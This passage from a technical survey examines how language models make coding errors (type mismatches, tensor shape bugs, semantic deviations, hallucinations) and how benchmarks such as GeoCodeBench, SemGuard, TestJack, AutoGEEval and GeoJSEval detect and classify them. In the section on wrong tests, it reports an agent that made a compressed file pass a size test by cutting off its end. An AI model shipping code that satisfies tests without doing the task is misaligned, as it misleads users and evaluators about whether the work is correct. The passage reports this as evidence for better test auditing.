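### Java and Python on the same problems

An older study, *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* (2023), compared Python with Java, which is statically typed. It tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on 2,033 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises with automatic tests. ChatGPT wrote one solution to each problem in each language. It solved 66.4% of the problems in Python and 69.1% in Java, a difference that was not statistically significant.

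Type mismatches were more common in Python than in Java. Of the 1,310 programs that failed, 1,082 gave wrong outputs and 177 didn't compile or crashed. Those 177 included 27 Python programs and 6 Java programs with a type mismatch, or about 30% of the Python errors and 7% of the Java errors. These percentages use the totals from the detailed categories, 90 for Python and 87 for Java, but the paper's text gives 80 and 97. Type mismatches occurred in 1.3% of all Python programs and 0.3% of all Java programs.

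This difference appears even though Java checks types more strictly. The study suggests that Python's flexible variables lead to unexpected behavior at runtime. Java also requires a declared type for most variables, so the types may have been in the model's context as it wrote. The sample is only 33 cases from one model, so it is hard to conclude more.

Java programs had more errors of some kinds. Invalid list positions caused 45 errors in Java programs and 25 in Python programs. Python accepts −1 as a position and returns the last item, whereas Java raises an exception, so some of these mistakes may have gone undetected in Python.

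One of the printed Java errors shows how a small difference between languages can cause a type mismatch. In simplified form, ChatGPT wrote `a ^ b > c`, where `^` combines two whole numbers bit by bit. The code needed to compare the combined number with `c`, but Java evaluates `b > c` first and gets true or false. It then reports "bad operand types for binary operator '^'" because `^` can't combine a number with a true-or-false value.

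C evaluates the expression in the same order but represents true and false as 1 and 0, so the code compiles but can give the wrong answer. With 5, 1 and 10, C computes `5 ^ 0`, gets 5 and treats it as true. The intended result is false, because `5 ^ 1` is 4, which is less than 10. Python applies `^` before the comparison and gives the intended answer. Expecting Java to follow Python's order would produce this error, but the study doesn't test whether that is the cause.

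Translating from Python causes a related problem, because Python code often doesn't state its types. Danial and Khan had Claude Sonnet 4 translate Python functions into WhyML. In a binary search, the model failed to find the right equivalent of Python's decimal numbers. In a function that sums an array, it responded to a variable named `list` by nesting list types inside one another.

### Tensor shapes

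Much of the data in scientific and machine-learning code is stored in tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. A tensor's shape is its size along each dimension. A table with 3 rows and 4 columns has shape (3, 4), and code that multiplies it by a list of 3 numbers will usually crash because the sizes don't match. Python gives every tensor the same type whatever its shape, so an ordinary type check can't catch this mismatch.

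*Benchmarking PhD-Level Coding in 3D Geometric Computer Vision* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoCodeBench, a set of 100 functions taken from the code behind 2025 research papers on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images. The model receives the paper and the source file with one function removed, and must write that function. About ten tests per function compare the new function's output with the original's. GPT-5 did best of the eight models, passing 36.6% of tests on average.

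Li and colleagues sorted the failures into functional, type, shape, syntax and import errors. Functional errors were the most common for every model, and type and shape errors were also frequent. Syntax and import errors were less common and occurred mainly in the weaker models.

Shape errors can also be silent, so counting crashes would miss some. Libraries such as PyTorch stretch a smaller tensor to match a larger one where their rules allow it. Suppose a program stores the predictions 1, 2 and 3 as a flat list and the correct answers, also 1, 2 and 3, as a column. When the program subtracts the answers from the predictions, PyTorch subtracts every answer from every prediction and returns nine differences. The average squared error is then 1.33 instead of 0.

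An argument can have the right type and shape but the wrong meaning. One GeoCodeBench task simulates how light reflects from a rough surface, and its helper functions need the square of the roughness. A model passed the roughness itself. Both are floating-point tensors of the same shape, so the program ran but drew highlights of the wrong form.

### How hard type errors are to repair

The models in *Unreliable in Practice?* received feedback after a failed test and could try again up to twice. The table gives the outcome for four kinds of compilation error.

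| Error | Still present | Gone, but a test fails | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Ownership and lifetime | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |

The models removed two-thirds of the type errors, but few of the repaired programs were correct. The researchers explain that adding an import takes one local edit, while fixing a type may require understanding how the rest of the program uses a value.

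This fits the first column, where type errors persisted more often than missing imports. The last column is harder to interpret because it depends on everything else in the program. Missing imports were more common on easy problems, where programs are more likely to be correct once they compile.

Runtime errors were even harder. Between 3.6% and 9.9% of the crashing programs eventually passed all their tests, depending on the kind of error.

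*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026) compares how well language models repair syntax, type and logic errors. Students at McGill University wrote the programs in OCaml, a statically typed language whose compiler infers most types, so programmers needn't write them. Fifty programs had a syntax error, 50 a type error and 50 a logic error. Nine models tried to repair each program five times, and graders checked whether the result was correct and free of needless changes.

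| Model | Syntax | Type | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.4% | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.4% | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.8% | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4% | 40.8% | 37.6% |
| Published average, nine models | 64.7% | 60.5% | 55.5% |

Averaging the nine models' individual scores gives results about two points lower than the published averages, but in the same order. Eight of the nine models did worse on type errors than on syntax errors, and eight did worse on logic errors than on type errors. With only 50 programs of each kind, a gap of four or five points is small.

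The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the models received the compiler's message for syntax and type errors. For logic errors they received the homework question but no failing test, so they had to find the fault as well as fix it. Some of the difference between type and logic errors may therefore come from the error message, which is itself a benefit of static typing.

When Zhang and colleagues had the models write whole homework assignments instead, the gap between strong and weak models was much wider. The code didn't compile in 8.7% of o3-mini's answers and 67.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

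### Enforcing types while the model writes

Mündler and colleagues tried to prevent type errors in TypeScript while the model was writing a program, rather than giving it feedback afterward. They put failed type checks at 94% of compilation errors. This category is broad because TypeScript's type checker also reports undeclared names, missing arguments and functions that might end without returning a value. It would include most of the categories that *Unreliable in Practice?* counts separately, which is why the figure is so much higher than Rust's 43.4%.

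A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. In constrained decoding, a program checks each token before accepting it. If the text so far could still become a valid program, the token stays. Otherwise the program sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. Formally, if L is the set of valid programs, the text has to stay within the prefix language of L:

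Lᵖ = { s : there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

An ordinary compiler can't check types in unfinished code because it rejects every incomplete program. Earlier systems checked unfinished code only for grammar. Types are harder to check, because the checker has to track every declared name and work out whether a half-written expression can still be completed to give the type that its position requires.

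In one MBPP task, CodeLlama 34B wrote `parseInt(num, 10)`, where `num` was a number. The call is grammatical, but `parseInt` needs text. The type-aware checker rejected the `, 10)`, searched for a way to convert a number to text, and allowed `.toString()` instead. With that continuation, the program was correct.

The researchers tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. Their type checker covers only part of TypeScript, so they used it only on programs that had failed to compile, which the models wrote again while the checker constrained their output. When models wrote functions from a description, compilation errors fell by an average of 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Enforcing only the grammar perfectly would have removed 9.0% and 4.9% of these errors.

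Correctness improved much less. The share of tasks solved rose by a relative 3.5% when models wrote functions from a description and 5.0% when they translated functions from Python. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. It could gain little more because only 17 of its 636 programs had originally failed to compile.

For repairing programs that didn't compile, the relative gain was 37.0%. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, went from 11.6% to 20.9% on HumanEval.

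For the stronger models, type errors were often the only thing wrong with a program. The constraint made 21 of Qwen2.5 32B's programs compile, and 15 of those passed their tests. For Gemma 2 27B, 17 of 26 passed. These rates are far above the 7.8% in the feedback experiment, but the tasks are very different. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short functions, which these models can mostly write, whereas a contest program with a type error probably has other faults too.

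The method increased the median time to write a function by 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. It also left some compilation errors, mainly because a model can get stuck when the method blocks its preferred token. For example, CodeLlama 34B tried to call `sort` on a number, which has no such method. The method steered it to `toString` instead, and the model kept adding calls to the same line until it ran out of space.

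## What counts as a semantic deviation?

Semantic deviation covers every program that runs but does the wrong thing, so the label groups mistakes that have little else in common.

### Five kinds of mistake

The examples in the table come from faulty programs in *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *SemGuard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

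| Kind | Task | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Misread task | use `register_value` as a key to look something up in a dictionary | treats it as one of the dictionary's values |
| Missed requirement | convert nanoseconds into a `Time` or a `LocalTime` | ignores `LocalTime` |
| Missing edge case | add up the sizes of some numbers and multiply by the product of their signs | allows for the signs 1 and −1 but not 0 |
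| Wrong algorithm | find the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers | keeps adding from the start of the list and never drops the early numbers |
| Logic slip | count the positions whose number is less than or equal to every number up to that point | uses `<` where the code needs `<=` |

On the list `[2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 4]`, the wrong algorithm returns 2, the smallest sum of any run of numbers starting at the first, but the right answer is 1. Fixing the slip means changing one character, fixing the wrong algorithm means rewriting the function body, and the others fall somewhere in between.

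The kinds overlap. The task about signs states that a sign can be 1, −1 or 0, so an annotator could just as well call the missing zero a missed requirement. Du and colleagues summarise a coarser scheme with two groups, defects in the algorithm (such as missing edge cases and wrong arithmetic) and failure to comply with the requirements, but the missing zero fits both. In Tambon and colleagues' scheme, it could be either Misinterpretation or Missing Corner Case.

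### What the code contradicts

Another way to classify faulty programs is by whether they contradict the user's request, the surrounding project, or facts about libraries and the world. The idea comes from research on chatbots, where a hallucination is a statement that conflicts with the model's input, its own earlier text, or known facts.

Liu and colleagues collected one program per task from each of five models on HumanEval and on CoderEval's 230 Python and 230 Java functions. The models were two small versions of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama-7B, GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two experts wrote the codebook by labelling 500 programs. Ten annotators labelled the rest, two to a program, with kappas from 0.76 to 0.96. The 3,120 programs contained 1,212 hallucinations, spread across 1,134 of them.

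Zhang and colleagues used only CoderEval's Python functions, but had six models each write ten programs per function, 13,800 in all. They didn't formally measure agreement on the labels, although one author reviewed all of them. GPT-3.5 solved 10.4% of the tasks on the first attempt, and the other five models solved about 3% or less.

The percentages are shares of all the hallucinations in each study.

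| The code contradicts | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| the request | 39.6%, mostly wrong behaviour | 43.5%, including 6.9% for security, speed or style |
| the surrounding code or project | 25.5%, mostly undefined variables (16.9%) and useless statements (6.6%) | 24.6%, mostly missing files or settings (12.4%) and undefined project functions (11.3%) |
| known facts | 34.9%, mostly about libraries and the project (26.0%) | 31.9%, mostly about APIs (20.4%) |

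The two columns look alike partly by coincidence, because the studies put mistakes about the project in different rows. Both studies include a faulty method for a class that keeps its keys in an attribute called `__order`. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B used `self.my_dict` and GPT-3.5 used `self.items`, neither of which exists in the class. Liu and colleagues call this a conflict with known facts, while Zhang and colleagues call it a conflict with the project.

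The studies also disagree about how much counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues count only explicit conflicts, which a reader can see without working through the logic. They compare two faulty programs for the same number sequence. They call the first a hallucination because it sets the term at position 1 to 1, although the task description gives it as 3. The second gets the stated terms right but tries to read a term before computing it. They don't call this a hallucination, because the model may have remembered the task and reasoned badly. They also exclude code that meets only some of the requirements, so the program that ignored `LocalTime`, which Zhang and colleagues call a hallucination, would probably not count under their definition.

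The narrow definition leaves out many failures. Of the 1,962 programs that failed in Liu and colleagues' data, 899 (46%) contained no hallucination. Another 71 programs contained one but still passed, for example because it was a useless but harmless statement.

Many hallucinations also aren't semantic deviations. An undefined variable causes a NameError, and CodeGen's call `datetime.timedelta(year=1)` is parameter misuse because `timedelta` has no `year` parameter. Zhang and colleagues class that call as a conflict with API knowledge. Only hallucinations that conflict with the request roughly correspond to semantic deviation, and some of those crash.

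Even an explicit conflict can have more than one explanation. CodeLlama-7B was asked for a program that computes the exclusive-or of two binary strings, which is 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. Its program gives 0 for two ones but 1 for every other pair, including two zeros, where the answer should be 0. Liu and colleagues think the model learned exclusive-or incorrectly, but concede that it could be a reasoning error.

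Conflicts with the requested behaviour were the most common type of hallucination for four of the five models, but only the third most common for DeepSeek-R1. That model had the fewest hallucinations overall but the highest share involving libraries and projects, which is unsurprising given that the prompts didn't include the project's code.

This scheme is useful mainly because each category suggests a remedy. When Liu and colleagues added related code from the project to the prompt, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved 26.5% of CoderEval's Python tasks instead of 14.8%, and programs with hallucinations fell from 62 to 29 in a sample of 144. For conflicts with the request, they had the model explain the requirements before writing code. On HumanEval, this cut programs with hallucinations from 30 to 16 in a sample of 115, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 61.6% to 54.3%. The extra step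 broke programs that had been correct, so reducing hallucinations did not improve the code overall for a model this small.

### Finding the line where a program goes wrong

SemGuard sorted the failures of two models with about 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder and QwenCoder, on MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. Semantic errors made up more than 60% of the failures, more than syntax and runtime errors combined. SemGuard then tried to catch these errors while the model was still writing, which required examples of the exact line where a program first departs from a correct one.

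The examples came from CodeNet, an archive of people's contest submissions. Each example pairs a correct submission with a wrong one that the same person wrote and that ran without crashing. Only pairs with a similarity above 0.9 were kept, measured by the Jaccard index over short word sequences.

If the two programs differed in only one line, that was the line of deviation. If they differed in several, the researchers used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to choose the line, because the first difference may be harmless. In one pair, the first difference was a renamed variable, and the fault was the second, a changed condition. The researchers then cut both programs off after the line of deviation and labelled one fragment correct and the other incorrect. The resulting dataset, SemDiff, contains 123,522 fragments from 998 problems.

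This method locates a semantic deviation, but only relative to one correct program, the author's corrected version. It also relies on human mistakes, so it may underrepresent mistakes specific to models.

A small model trained on the fragments then scores a program after each new line, from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.5 or below, SemGuard deletes the line, makes its first token less likely and has the code-writing model try again, up to three times. In one example, the line `C = []` lowered the score to 0.38, and its replacement, `for i in s:`, raised it to 0.76.

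The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. ROCODE is an earlier method that runs each finished program on tests, looks for the point where it went wrong and rewrites it from there.

| Model and test set | Ordinary sampling | ROCODE | SemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, SemDiff | 30.3 | 35.8 | 38.1 |
| QwenCoder 7B, SemDiff | 30.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, MBPP | 53.9 | 56.5 | 58.2 |
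| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 7.7 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B, LiveCodeBench | 5.6 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that SemGuard improved CodeLlama's LiveCodeBench score by 48.92%, but this is a relative gain, from 5.56% to 8.28%, and CodeLlama did slightly better with ROCODE. SemDiff's test set has only 120 problems, so SemGuard's lead over ROCODE with QwenCoder amounts to about one problem. SemGuard's clearer advantages are that it needs no tests and took 13 seconds per task with DeepSeek-Coder, against 32.5 for ROCODE. They also report that it produced 19.86% fewer semantic errors than ROCODE on SemDiff.

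Before these comparisons, the code-writing models received extra training on correct solutions, because the original versions made so many compilation and runtime errors that they hid the semantic ones. SemGuard may miss logic faults that span several functions or files, and it is less reliable on very short programs, where it has little context for judging a line.

### Removing parts of the prompt

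If semantic errors come from misunderstanding the task, they should increase when the prompt contains less information about it. Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025) tested this in *CodeSCM* with GPT-4 Turbo, WizardCoder-15B and Llama-3-8B. They removed one part of the prompt at a time: the English description, the surrounding code, the function's name (replaced with `func`) or the input-output examples.

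These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval+, where it solved 81.7% of the tasks with the full prompt. All figures are in percentage points, and the last four columns show changes in each category's share of failures.

| Part removed | Drop in tasks solved | Semantic | Runtime | Syntax | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 42.1 | +26.1 | −18.7 | −8.2 | +0.8 |
| Function name | 18.9 | −7.0 | −8.5 | −3.1 | +18.6 |
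| Examples | 5.5 | +0.6 | +1.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Surrounding code | 1.8 | +1.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The last four columns must show changes in error share, not in error counts as Gupta and colleagues describe them, because each row adds up to zero (apart from rounding) while total failures rose. Removing the description raised failures from 18.3% to 60.4% of tasks, so the number of crashes may have gone up even though their share fell.

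Removing the description raised the share of semantic errors by 8 to 26 percentage points for all three models, on both HumanEval+ and a version of MBPP+. Removing the other parts had mixed effects.

GPT-4 Turbo solved 39.6% of the HumanEval+ tasks even when the prompt contained no description. It could infer some tasks from the function's name and the examples, and may have seen others in training. In 11.5% of the tasks, it wrote the function's original name although the function was named `func` in the prompt. If the tests called `func`, such a program would fail even if its logic were correct, so some of the errors that followed the removal of the name may not come from misunderstanding the task.

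In the experiment, withholding the user's intent caused semantic errors. Such errors also occur when the description is complete, so the experiment doesn't establish that missing intent causes most of them.

### When the task is ambiguous

Code is sometimes labelled a semantic deviation when the fault is in the prompt, as with the mean of a two-number list in the opening section. Liu and colleagues give the example of "merging two integer lists", which could mean joining them end to end or adding them item by item.

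The study's figures suggest that unclear task descriptions rarely cause hallucinations. Annotators traced 1.9% of hallucinating programs to an ambiguous or incomplete description, 26.2% to missing specialist knowledge, such as details of the project, and 80.9% to the model itself. The figures add up to more than 100% because annotators could assign several causes to one program. As a check, the researchers rewrote the four HumanEval descriptions that annotators had blamed for one model's hallucinations, and only one of the four new programs still contained a hallucination.

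The 1.9% is probably too low for semantic deviations in general. Annotators blamed the model whenever they saw no obvious flaw in the prompt, and they could see the reference solution, which makes the intended meaning look more obvious than it was. The definition also required an explicit conflict with the request, which excludes programs that follow one reasonable reading of an ambiguous request. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists ambiguous requirements and missing context among the causes of hallucination but doesn't give a share for each.

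It is better to decide case by case whether the prompt or the program is at fault. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) does this for coding agents, which work on whole projects and run their own code. One task asked for output to a file whose name follows a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, but did not explain what to do if the file name itself contains a colon. The reference solution handled this case, but many agents' programs did not. *TestJack* reports this as a defect in the prompt and doesn't count it against the programs.

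Some cases remain undecided even after a careful reading. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) rechecked the labels of programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a collection of short buggy programs) and left 29 cases as ambiguous. An "undecided" category is more accurate than counting such programs as semantic deviations, but few error counts include one.

### When the tests are wrong

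Recent measurements suggest that tests miss many semantic deviations. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 runs by agents using models including Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, all of which had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each run, one agent read the task description and the submitted code, then wrote new tests for requirements that the code might break. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and the submitted code failed. A second agent then checked that the description required the tested behaviour.

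Of the 4,487 runs that passed the original tests, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one valid new test. Counting these as failures lowers the share of all 8,862 runs that solved their task from 50.6% to 33.2%. The original tests had recorded 4,375 failures, so the newly found ones would make up about a quarter of the corrected total, and any breakdown of the original failures would have left them out.

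In one of these tasks, an agent had to let programmers assign values to a list in reverse order. Its code copied the values one at a time, which works if they come from a different list. But `a[::-1] = a`, which should turn `[1, 2, 3]` into `[3, 2, 1]`, gives `[1, 2, 1]`, because the code overwrites the 3 before reading it. The official tests used only separate lists. In another task, the tests checked that a compressed file was smaller than an earlier one. The agent's code made the file small enough by cutting off its end, so it was no longer a valid compressed file.

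The 34.4% figure depends on language models' judgement of what each description requires, though each judgement comes with a test that anyone can rerun. The method also assumes that the reference solution is correct.

Short contest problems have better tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents write new tests for 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder, then ran them on 20,375 human-written programs that the site had accepted. At least 906 (4.4%) were wrong. One agent's tests caught 589 of these, of which 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed, so most of the errors that got past the official tests were semantic.

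Other benchmarks had more basic problems. *CodeAssay* (2026) audited its own benchmark and rated the tests of 111 out of 138 tasks as needing revision or rejection. In the MBPP data that *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* examined, each test defined a checking function with three assertions but never called it, so the assertions never ran. This flaw probably arose when someone repackaged the benchmark, since MBPP's own tests are plain assertions. The same paper found a defect in one of HumanEval's reference solutions.

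Added tests can be wrong too, especially when a model writes them. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) reports that only 70.8% of the 541 model-written tests that researchers could check on CodeContests, a set of contest problems, had the right expected output, so the rest would fail a correct program.

A test can also use an input that the task rules out. If a problem specifies that a network contains no loops, a program that fails on a loop is not wrong. Xie and colleagues wrote a separate check of each input against the problem's rules and discarded 1,094 apparently faulty programs that had failed only on forbidden inputs, more than the 906 they confirmed as faulty. The expected answers also needed checking. For one agent's findings, they had used the answer on which eight accepted solutions agreed, but a vote among a larger group of accepted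 programs overturned it in 125 cases.

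## How do evaluation programs sort errors automatically?

A failed test shows that a program is wrong but not what kind of mistake it contains. Dou and colleagues' annotators spent 2,400 person-hours sorting about 5,000 bugs by hand, so most large evaluations use software instead. In automated error capture, an evaluation program runs the generated code, records how it fails and applies fixed rules to choose a category.

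### Sorting by exception name

The simplest rule sorts each failure by the name of the exception it raises. *CodeTD* (2026), a study of how to detect faulty code from attention patterns inside the model that wrote it, does this for HumanEval and MBPP, with twelve Python exceptions and a timeout as its categories. Most failures were AssertionErrors, so the rule puts most of the mistakes in one category.

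*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) links each exception to a kind of mistake. It treats an AssertionError as a logical mistake, a TypeError or ValueError as a misunderstanding about types or values, a NameError as incomplete code, and an IndexError or KeyError as a missed edge case. These are reasonable guesses about typical cases, but a NameError can also come from a missing import.

TypeError is an especially vague name. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), researchers ran Python samples and asked models to predict what would happen. TypeError was the most common exception, with 358 cases, while NameError had 3. According to the paper, expert Python programmers also use TypeError as a broad category that they extend for their own purposes. Gemini 3 Pro predicted only about 28% of the TypeErrors, so a model's prediction is a poor substitute for running the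 code.

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), which tests whole classes, takes exception names from test reports and puts any that come from a library rather than standard Python under "Other". Libraries often raise their own exceptions when a program passes a bad argument, so this rule can hide API misuse. The study also adds up errors across test cases, so a single mistake in a class's constructor (the code that sets up each new object) can count once for every test.

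Other programs sort errors by the stage at which the failure happened. *XREPOTEST* (2026) sorts failures in unit tests that models wrote in five languages, and checks the stages in a fixed order. It can look for type and API errors in the compiler's messages for Rust and Go, but for Julia, PHP and Ruby it looks for them only after the code has started running. It counts an empty reply as a syntax or compilation failure.

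*Unreliable in Practice?* gave the sorting to a language model instead of writing rules.

### Testing Earth Engine code

*AutoGEEval* (2025) tests code for Google Earth Engine, Google's cloud service for storing and analyzing satellite images and maps. A group at Wuhan University started with the 1,374 functions in Earth Engine's documentation and dropped 49 that no longer worked. The language model Qwen2.5-Max then wrote one task for each of the remaining 1,325, and five experts checked and corrected the tasks.

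Each task gives the model a function's name, its parameters and a description in English. For example, a function might compare two bands of a satellite image, which are layers that each record one range of wavelengths. The model writes the body of the function without seeing the reference code.

The evaluation program then inserts the test's values, such as a particular image, and runs the code on Earth Engine. If the code fails, the program uses the error message to choose a category. Otherwise it saves the result to a file, and a second program compares that result with the reference answer.

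The comparison depends on the type of the result. Earth Engine has 26 output types in these tasks, but the program saves many of them in shared formats. Points, polygons and collections of shapes all become GeoJSON, a text format for geographical data, so one method of comparison can work for all of them.

Images need a tolerance, because two correct calculations can differ slightly in a few pixels. An image passes if it meets three conditions:

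- The mean absolute error, which is the average difference per pixel, is at most 0.01.
- The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the squared differences grow, is at least 50.
- The structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern, is at least 0.99.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the generated image is one unit too bright everywhere. Its mean absolute error is 1 and its signal-to-noise ratio is about 48, so it fails. If only one pixel in 200 is a unit too bright, the mean absolute error is 0.005 and the image passes.

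### Testing map code in JavaScript

Several of the same researchers then adapted the design to JavaScript, the language that web browsers run. *GeoJSEval* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) covers 432 functions from five libraries. Turf.js, JSTS and Geolib do calculations with shapes and coordinates, while Leaflet and OpenLayers draw interactive maps. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 2,071 test cases, and five experts reviewed them. Some cases test whether the code can handle extreme inputs.

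The first steps are the same as for Earth Engine. The model writes a function from its header, and the program inserts the test values and runs the code, stopping it after 30 seconds. The program then checks the type of the result. If the task expects a GeoJSON feature (a shape with information attached, such as a place name) and the function returns an ordinary object, the program records an output type error and doesn't compare the values.

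If the type is right, the program applies a comparison function E(y, a), where y is the generated code's result and a is the reference answer. E is true under these conditions:

| Kind of result | E(y, a) is true if |
|---|---|
| Number | \|y − a\| < ε, where ε is a small tolerance |
| Text, or true/false | y = a |
| Array (a list of values) | y and a contain the same elements, in any order |
| JSON object (named values) | y and a have the same names and exactly the same values |
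| GeoJSON | the shapes and their attached information agree |
| Map or map layer | f(y) = a, where f extracts a property that can be compared |

The last row is needed because a map object has no simple value. For a function that moves a map, f might be `map.getCenter()`, which returns the coordinates of the map's centre. The program adds this call after the generated code. It also takes screenshots of maps drawn with Leaflet and OpenLayers, but people use them only to review unclear cases, so a map with the right centre but the wrong colours could pass.

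Ignoring the order of an array can let incorrect code pass. A function that should sort a list would pass if it returned the list unsorted, and one that should return a longitude and then a latitude would pass if it swapped them. But Chen and colleagues also describe their method a second way, in which the program compares arrays value by value and both mistakes would fail.

The exact match for JSON objects can instead be too strict. In JavaScript, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which matches 0.3 within the tolerance if it is a bare number. Inside a JSON object, the formula would reject it.

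### The category rules and the results

The two frameworks assign categories as follows.

| What happened | AutoGEEval | GeoJSEval |
|---|---|---|
| Code can't be parsed | syntax error | syntax error |
| Missing import | syntax error | syntax error |
| Wrong or missing argument, or an attribute that doesn't exist | parameter error | attribute or parameter error |
| Result of the wrong type | invalid answer | output type error |
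| Right type, wrong value | invalid answer | invalid answer |
| Code runs too long | runtime error, after 180 seconds | runtime error, after 30 seconds |
| Server keeps failing | network error, after three retries | no category |
| Unnecessary import | no category | other error |

Each group tested 18 models, the first group in spring 2025 and the second that summer, so all the models are now old. Twelve models appear in both studies, including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and several sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives each category's share of failures, with the range across all 18 models and the average for the shared twelve.

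| Category | AutoGEEval, range | AutoGEEval, 12 models | GeoJSEval, range | GeoJSEval, 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.2–13.1% | 4.1% | 3.4–32.5% | 17.0% |
| Attribute or parameter | 55.7–85.7% | 80.8% | 6.5–17.4% | 9.9% |
| Wrong output type | part of "invalid answer" | | 1.5–21.9% | 13.0% |
| Invalid answer | 8.4–37.2% | 14.9% | 46.2–78.3% | 59.4% |
| Anything else | 0–0.6% | 0.2% | 0–1.9% | 0.7% |

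Parameter errors were the largest category for every model on Earth Engine, and the researchers concluded that the models had largely mastered syntax but lacked specialist knowledge, such as the names of datasets and bands. In JavaScript, invalid answers were the largest category for every model, and the researchers concluded that the models had trouble choosing the right function and understanding the spatial task.

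Shares can again mislead when we compare models. GeoCode-GPT is CodeLlama-7B with extra training on geospatial code. On Earth Engine, syntax errors made up 13.1% of its errors, the highest share of any model, against 1.4% for CodeLlama-7B. GeoCode-GPT failed on the first attempt about as often as CodeLlama-7B (41% and 43%), so the proportion of programs with syntax errors also rose, from roughly 0.6% to 5.4%. But GeoCode-GPT's programs were more than three times as long, which gave it more chances to make such errors.

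### Libraries or rules?

The frameworks' different treatment of return types hides part of the gap between their results rather than explaining it. Earth Engine programs that return the wrong type count as invalid answers, while GeoJSEval puts them in a separate category, output type errors. For a fair comparison, adding those errors to GeoJSEval's invalid answers gives 72.4% for the twelve shared models, compared with 14.9% on Earth Engine.

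DeepSeek-V3 failed 28% of the Earth Engine tasks and 34% of the JavaScript tasks on the first attempt. If each error type made up a similar share of its failures on every attempt, about 21% of its Earth Engine programs had a parameter error, compared with 6% of its JavaScript programs, and about 7% of its Earth Engine programs ran but returned something wrong, compared with 26% in JavaScript.

The most likely explanation is that Earth Engine rejects mistakes that JavaScript tolerates. Google's servers check each request and return an error if, for example, an image has no band with the requested name. JavaScript lets a call omit arguments. If `area(width, height)` multiplies its two arguments, `area(3)` returns `NaN` ("not a number") and the program continues. The equivalent Python call raises a `TypeError`.

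Some of GeoJSEval's invalid answers are therefore probably API misuse that raised no error in JavaScript. Chen and colleagues list choosing the wrong function as one cause of invalid answers.

Test design may also contribute to the gap. GeoJSEval has nearly five test cases per function, including some extreme inputs, so it has more chances to expose code that works only in ordinary cases than AutoGEEval, which has one test per function. GeoJSEval's exact matching of JSON objects may also reject some correct answers. Neither paper measures these effects. The libraries and the language probably account for most of the gap, but confirming this would require running the same programs under both sets of rules.

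AutoGEEval's "parameter error" category is also broader than parameter misuse as defined here. It includes messages such as "has no attribute", which usually mean that the model called a function that doesn't exist, and "not found", which can mean that a dataset is missing. The 55.7–85.7% range is therefore closer to an estimate of all API misuse.

### Errors in the wrong category

Under both sets of rules, missing imports count as syntax errors, which typically appear as a `SyntaxError`. But a missing import doesn't break the language's grammar, and in JavaScript it causes a `ReferenceError`. GeoJSEval's rules link a `ReferenceError` to attribute or parameter errors, so a missing import fits two categories. This probably has little effect on GeoJSEval's figures, because the program loads all five libraries before it runs the generated code.

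Unnecessary imports can also end up in the wrong category. The prompt tells the models not to import the libraries again, but some do, and the rules put this under "other error". In an ordinary browser script, an `import` statement is a SyntaxError, while the older `require` function usually causes a ReferenceError. A program that sorts by exception name would put the first under syntax and the second under attributes and parameters. "Other" makes up at most 1.7% of any model's failures, so such imports are either rare or partly misclassified. If many are under syntax, that would help explain why the twelve shared models had about four times as high a share of syntax errors in JavaScript as on Earth Engine.

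GeoJSEval's rules also don't clearly cover some crashes. JavaScript libraries often throw a plain `Error` when given a bad argument. This is neither a `TypeError` nor a `ReferenceError`, and GeoJSEval's "runtime error" category covers only code that takes too long.

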